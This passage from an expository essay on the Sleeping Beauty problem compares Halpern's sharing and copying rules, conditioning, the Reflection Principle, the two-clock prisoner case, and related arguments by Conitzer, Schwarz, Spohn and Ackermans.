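Once the guard has heard the bell, the sharing rule makes it equally likely that it rang in the first hour or the second. Under the copying rule, the probability that it rang in the first hour is 2/3, because he remembers the bell at two later moments if it rang in the first hour but at only one if it rang in the second. This supports Halpern's claim, since the guard has the same difficulty as Beauty even though he has forgotten nothing.

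### Frequencies, bets and being told the day

Frequencies do not settle which rule is right, because the coin lands heads in half of all experiments but only a third of all awakenings follow heads. For an agent with a clock, the frequency per experiment and the frequency per moment are the same.

Bets lead to the same ambiguity. If Beauty wins a dollar each time she wakes up and guesses the coin correctly, always saying "tails" earns her $1 on average and always saying "heads" earns her $0.50. If the researchers pay at most one dollar per experiment, either answer earns her $0.50 on average.

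Christopher Hitchcock devised a set of bets that guarantees a loss for a Beauty who assigns heads a probability of 1/2. On Sunday she pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on tails. At each awakening she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 on heads. She considers every bet fair, but she loses $5 overall either way. After heads she loses $15 and gains $10, and after tails she gains $15 and loses $10 at each of her two awakenings.

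Halpern replies with bets that also guarantee a loss for a Beauty who gives heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes up. On Sunday she pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on heads. When she wakes up, she pays $20 for a bet that returns $30 on tails, and the researchers settle this bet only once per experiment, however often she accepts it. After heads she gains $15 and loses $20, and after tails she loses $15 and gains $10, so she again loses $5 either way.

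In Elga's own argument for 1/3, Beauty should consider heads and tails equally likely if she learns that it is Monday. He infers that before learning the day, she should consider "Monday and heads" as likely as "Monday and tails". If the coin landed tails, she has no reason to favour either day, so "Monday and tails" is as likely as "Tuesday and tails". All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and each has probability 1/3.

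Halpern accepts Elga's claim about a Beauty who learns that it is Monday, but the Beauty in the story doesn't learn this. Her probability of heads given that it is Monday can differ from the probability she would have if she learned it. In Halpern's example, the researchers tell her the day on Monday with probability α, and she forgets it by Tuesday. Under the sharing rule, she gives heads 1/2 if they tell her. If they don't, and each day gets an equal share of a tails run's probability, she gives heads 2/3 supposing it is Monday.

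Halpern also states that in this model Beauty assigns heads probability 1/2 when she wakes up and nobody tells her the day. The sharing rule gives (1 − α)/(2 − α), which is 1/3 if α is 1/2. The value is lower because it may be Tuesday in a run where the researchers told her the day on Monday, and she would be awake on that Tuesday only after tails. The mistake does not affect his objection to Elga, because the probabilities 1/2 and 2/3 still differ.

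### Conditioning

The usual way to update probabilities is conditioning. When an agent learns E, its new probability for U is its old probability for U given E. Halpern asks when agents update this way. He considers only statements about whole runs, such as "the coin lands heads", whose truth does not change with time.

Let P be the agent's probabilities at time m and P′ its probabilities at time m + 1, and let I be its information set at time m + 1. If the agent has perfect recall and a clock, then:

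P′(U) = P(U | I⁻)

Here I⁻ is the set of points one step before those in I. The agent conditions on having been at a point that could lead to its present situation.

Without a clock, stepping back once does not always lead to the agent's previous information set. The points in I⁻ may still belong to I if the agent has not noticed the step. Halpern therefore conditions on the runs that the agent still considers possible. For an agent with perfect recall that uses the sharing rule:

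P′(U) = P(U | the run passes through I)

This holds with or without a clock because, by the history condition, every history in the new information set extends one in the old set. Every run through the new set therefore also passes through the old one. Under the sharing rule, P is the probability of runs given that they pass through the old set. Conditioning P on the runs that also pass through the new set gives the probabilities that the sharing rule assigns at the new set.

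The copying rule does not satisfy this equation, because n can change from one information set to the next. Both of Beauty's runs pass through her waking information set, so conditioning leaves her Sunday probability for heads at 1/2. The copying rule lowers it to 1/3. For the guard, the copying rule initially makes tb twice as likely as bt. Conditioning on the bell would preserve this ratio, but after the bell the copying rule makes bt twice as likely as tb.

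Conditioning can also fail for an agent that has a clock but lacks perfect recall. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin, sees it land heads and then forgets the result, though it still knows the time and remembers the toss. Its probability for heads falls from 1 to 1/2. Conditioning cannot produce this change, because it never lowers a probability of 1. The other rule fails too, because the two rules agree for an agent with a clock.

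### The Reflection Principle

Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, in the general form that Halpern uses, requires an agent's present probability for a statement to lie between the lowest and highest probabilities it might give that statement at a chosen later time. For example, if an agent is certain that tomorrow it will give heads a probability of 1/3, it should give heads a probability of 1/3 today.

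Let Q₁, …, Qₖ be the probabilities the agent would have in each of the information sets it might be in at the later time. Halpern proves that if the agent has perfect recall and uses the sharing rule, there are weights α₁, …, αₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that:

P(U) = α₁Q₁(U) + … + αₖQₖ(U)

If a run passes through two of the information sets, an agent with perfect recall remembers the earlier set when it is in the later one, so every run through the later set has also passed through the earlier one. So for any two information sets, either all the runs through one also pass through the other, or no run passes through both. The groups of runs that are not contained in a larger group therefore divide up all the possibilities. We give each of these groups a weight equal to its probability, and give the others weight 0. A weighted average lies within the range of the numbers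 averaged, so Reflection holds.

Reflection fails in the same cases as conditioning. Under the copying rule, Beauty assigns heads probability 1/2 on Sunday, although she is certain that she will assign it 1/3 on Monday. The agent that has just seen a coin land heads is certain of the result, but it may know that in a year it will have forgotten and will assign heads 1/2.

### The prisoner with two clocks

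Frank Arntzenius presented a case, which he credits to John Collins, in which Reflection seems to fail although nobody forgets anything. A prisoner has two clocks that run at the right speed. When he first sees them, clock A reads 6 p.m. and clock B reads 7 p.m. One of them is right, and he considers each equally likely to be the right one. A fair coin determines whether the light in his cell goes out at midnight (heads) or stays on (tails). There are four runs, each with probability 1/4:

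| Run | Correct clock | Coin | Light when A reads 11:30 and B reads 12:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | heads | on |
| 2 | A | tails | on |
| 3 | B | heads | off |
| 4 | B | tails | on |

When clock A reads 11:30 and the light is on, run 3 is excluded, so the prisoner assigns heads probability 1/3. Halpern prints 2/3 at one point, but his later calculation correctly uses 1/3. An hour earlier, when A reads 10:30 and B reads 11:30, the light is on in all four runs and the prisoner assigns heads probability 1/2. Each run contributes at most one point to each of these information sets, so the sharing and copying rules agree.

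If A is right, then when it is really 11:30 the prisoner will see A read 11:30 and give heads a probability of 1/3. If B is right, he will see A read 10:30 at that time and give heads 1/2. The two cases are equally likely, so his average probability for heads at 11:30 is 5/12, less than the 1/2 he gives it now. The general form of Reflection still holds, but only because the weighted average can give 1/2 a weight of 1 and 1/3 a weight of 0.

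Halpern thinks these weights are strange only by the standards of agents who know the time. For an agent who knows the time, the weight of an information set is the probability that the agent will be in it at the later time. But the prisoner is certain to see clock A read 10:30 with the light on at some point. He does not know whether this will happen at 10:30 or 11:30.

Arntzenius also points out that the prisoner cannot trust his future opinion about the clocks. If at 11:30 he gives "B is right" a probability of 1/3, he must be in run 1 or run 2, so B is wrong. Halpern replies that the prisoner should trust the later beliefs he can identify, and he cannot identify his belief at 11:30 because he does not know when it is 11:30. In *Stopping to reflect*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) analyse the general case, in which the agent may not recognise the later moment when it arrives.

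The difficulty disappears if the prisoner knows the time. Suppose that A is right and the jailer turns off the light by his own watch, which agrees with either A or B. At 11:30 the light is on with probability 3/4, in which case the prisoner gives heads probability 1/3. It is off with probability 1/4, in which case he is certain of heads. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, as it should be.

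In one sense, though, the original prisoner already has a clock, because he knows exactly how long ago he first saw the clocks, even though he doesn't know what time of day it was then. If we count events from that moment, all the histories in each information set have the same length, so the model is synchronous. Reflection causes no trouble if the later moment is "when A reads 11:30", which he can recognise. The puzzle arises because Arntzenius specifies the later moment by the time of day.

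Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, considers a prisoner who has no clock and must rely on his inner sense of time. The light stays on after midnight only if he will go free, which he initially gives probability 1/2. At one in the morning, before looking at the light, he gives probability 31/36 that it is midnight or later. If he will go free, the light is certain to be on. Otherwise, it is on only if it is still before midnight, which has probability 5/36. Seeing it on therefore raises his probability of going free to 36/41, or about 88%. His rough sense of time gives him useful evidence even though he can't be certain that midnight has passed.

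### What happens if we include the sleep

Halpern acknowledges that Beauty no longer has perfect recall if the model includes her sleep. If the coin lands tails, she is awake, then asleep, then awake again, so she returns to a state she has left. The same happens to the absentminded driver if the model includes the road between the exits.

Adding the sleep does not change either answer. Her waking information set still contains one point after heads and two after tails, so the sharing rule still gives 1/2 and the copying rule 1/3. The rules disagree only if some run passes through the same information set at two different times. This can happen if the agent stays in the set without noticing time pass, or leaves it and comes back. Only leaving and coming back involves forgetting, but neither can happen if the agent has a clock. Halpern is therefore right that the dispute between 1/2 and 1/3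 requires asynchrony but not forgetting.

In the original story, however, the forgetting causes the asynchrony. If Beauty remembered her Monday awakening, she would always know the day. A calendar beside the bed would also tell her the day, even if the drug still erased her memory. In either case, she would assign heads a probability of 1/2 on Monday, and if she woke up on Tuesday, she would be certain of tails.

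Forgetting also affects the choice between the rules. Halpern favours the sharing rule because it satisfies Reflection, but his theorem assumes perfect recall. Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) shows how badly the sharing rule can perform when the agent forgets. (The halfer rule agrees with the sharing rule on statements about whole runs.) In his example, the researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday and toss two fair coins. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she cannot tell the coins apart, and on Tuesday she does not remember Monday.

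Suppose she sees heads. The sharing rule then gives a probability of 1/3 that both coins landed the same way. Her observation excludes only the case of two tails, the rule gives each of the other three cases 1/3, and the coins match in only one of them. If she sees tails, she also gives a match 1/3. So on Sunday she gives a match 1/2, although she is certain that she will give it 1/3 on both days. The copying rule still gives 1/2 after she sees heads, because the case of two heads contributes two points and the other two cases one each. This answer seems obvious, since one fair coin tells her nothing about whether the other matches it.

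Conitzer then supposes that, after Beauty sees heads, the researchers tell her what day it is. If it is Monday, only "heads, heads" and "heads, tails" remain, so under the sharing rule the probability of a match rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same happens if it is Tuesday. Beauty therefore knows in advance that her probability will rise whichever day it is, even though she neither sleeps nor forgets anything between seeing the coin and learning the day.

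This does not contradict Halpern's theorem. If the coins land differently, Beauty sees heads and then tails in one run, and tails and then heads in another. When she sees heads, she cannot tell whether she saw tails the day before, so she lacks perfect recall even if we leave out the sleep. But the original Beauty also forgets, so it is doubtful that she should use a rule that works only for agents who forget nothing.

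Conitzer considers one way for halfers to avoid the problem. Beauty could treat her present awakening as a random choice from all her awakenings in the actual run. She is then certain to see heads if both coins landed heads, and has a 1/2 chance of seeing heads if only one did. Once she sees heads, the probability that the coins match is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. But if the researchers let her sleep through every day whose coin landed tails, she sees heads at every awakening, and the same method gives 1/3. The probability she should assign to a match on seeing heads would therefore depend on whether the researchers would have woken her to see tails.

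### Is it the forgetting after all?

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, treats the problem as a pure case of losing information, the opposite of Halpern's diagnosis. If the coin lands tails, Beauty loses whatever she learns on Monday. Schwarz asks which way of updating she should expect, on Sunday, to make her later beliefs most accurate. He counts both awakenings. If only Monday's counted, she should wake up certain that it is Monday and give heads probability 1/2, but after tails the same certainty would make her badly wrong on Tuesday.

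Averaging accuracy over the two awakenings after tails gives heads a probability of 1/2 and each of those awakenings 1/4. Adding it instead gives all three awakenings equal weight, so heads gets 1/3. Choosing between averaging and adding is therefore the same as choosing between sharing and copying. Schwarz favours 1/2, but he agrees with the thirders that Beauty's evidence when she wakes up supports 1/3. In his view, an agent at risk of losing information should not always proportion its beliefs to its present evidence. His explanation fits the Beauty who takes the drug, but it cannot explain why the agent in Halpern's second story faces the same question, because she has lost no information.

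Spohn argues that the puzzle combines uncertainty about the time, forgetting, and the need to foresee changes in one's own beliefs. He proposes separate rules for the passage of time and for forgetting. An agent that forgets something about one question should keep its conditional probabilities given each possible answer F to that question:

P′(A) = Σ P(A | F) P′(F)

For example, if you forget a shop's hours and so become less sure that it is open, you should not change your estimate of how likely it is to have bread if it is open. The rule requires that each possible answer had a positive probability before the agent forgot, so it does not cover the agent that was certain of heads and then forgot the result. Spohn himself defends 1/3.

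Ackermans argues for 1/3 by supposing that Beauty has a lucid dream on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands, and can reason as well in it as when awake. In the dream she does not know which day it is and has learned nothing about the coin, so she gives heads a probability of 1/2. Part of that 1/2 must belong to "heads and Tuesday", which she cannot yet exclude. When the researchers wake her, she can exclude it, because they would not wake her on Tuesday after heads.

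Let x be the probability she assigns to "heads and Monday" in the dream. After she conditions on being woken, her probability for heads is x/(x + 1/2), which is less than 1/2 because x is less than 1/2. If in the dream she considers the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, x is 1/4 and her probability for heads after conditioning is 1/3.

Ackermans directs this argument at halfers who follow David Lewis and let Beauty condition on information about the day. Lewis held that she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. "Double halfers" keep the probability at 1/2 in both cases, as the sharing rule does if we apply it to the runs she still considers possible. Double halfers can resist the argument by moving all the probability of "heads and Tuesday" to "heads and Monday" when she wakes.

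To show how implausible this is, Ackermans imagines that you consider all thirty days of June equally likely to be today. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands heads, you will die within five seconds unless today is 1 June. If you survive, conditioning lowers the probability of heads to 1/31, but a rule that moved all the probability of heads to 1 June would leave it at 1/2.

A Lewisian halfer could reply that Beauty's sleep is dreamless. Ackermans answers that a dream gives her no information about the coin, so it shouldn't affect what she believes after waking. But dreams don't restore her memory. After tails she dreams, wakes up, forgets and dreams again. Halpern's theorem about conditioning does not apply, because she returns to a state she has left.

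The copying rule handles the dream without difficulty, giving each of the four dreaming possibilities probability 1/4. When Beauty wakes up, it removes one and gives the other three 1/3 each. In general, we can give every point in a model a fixed weight equal to the probability of its run. The copying rule then conditions these weights on the agent's current information set, rather than conditioning the probabilities the agent had for whole runs at the previous moment. Milano goes further in *Bayesian Beauty*, arguing that a standard Bayesian framework can represent the problem, and that 1/3 then satisfies the usual principles of rationality and does not expose Beauty to bets that guarantee a loss.
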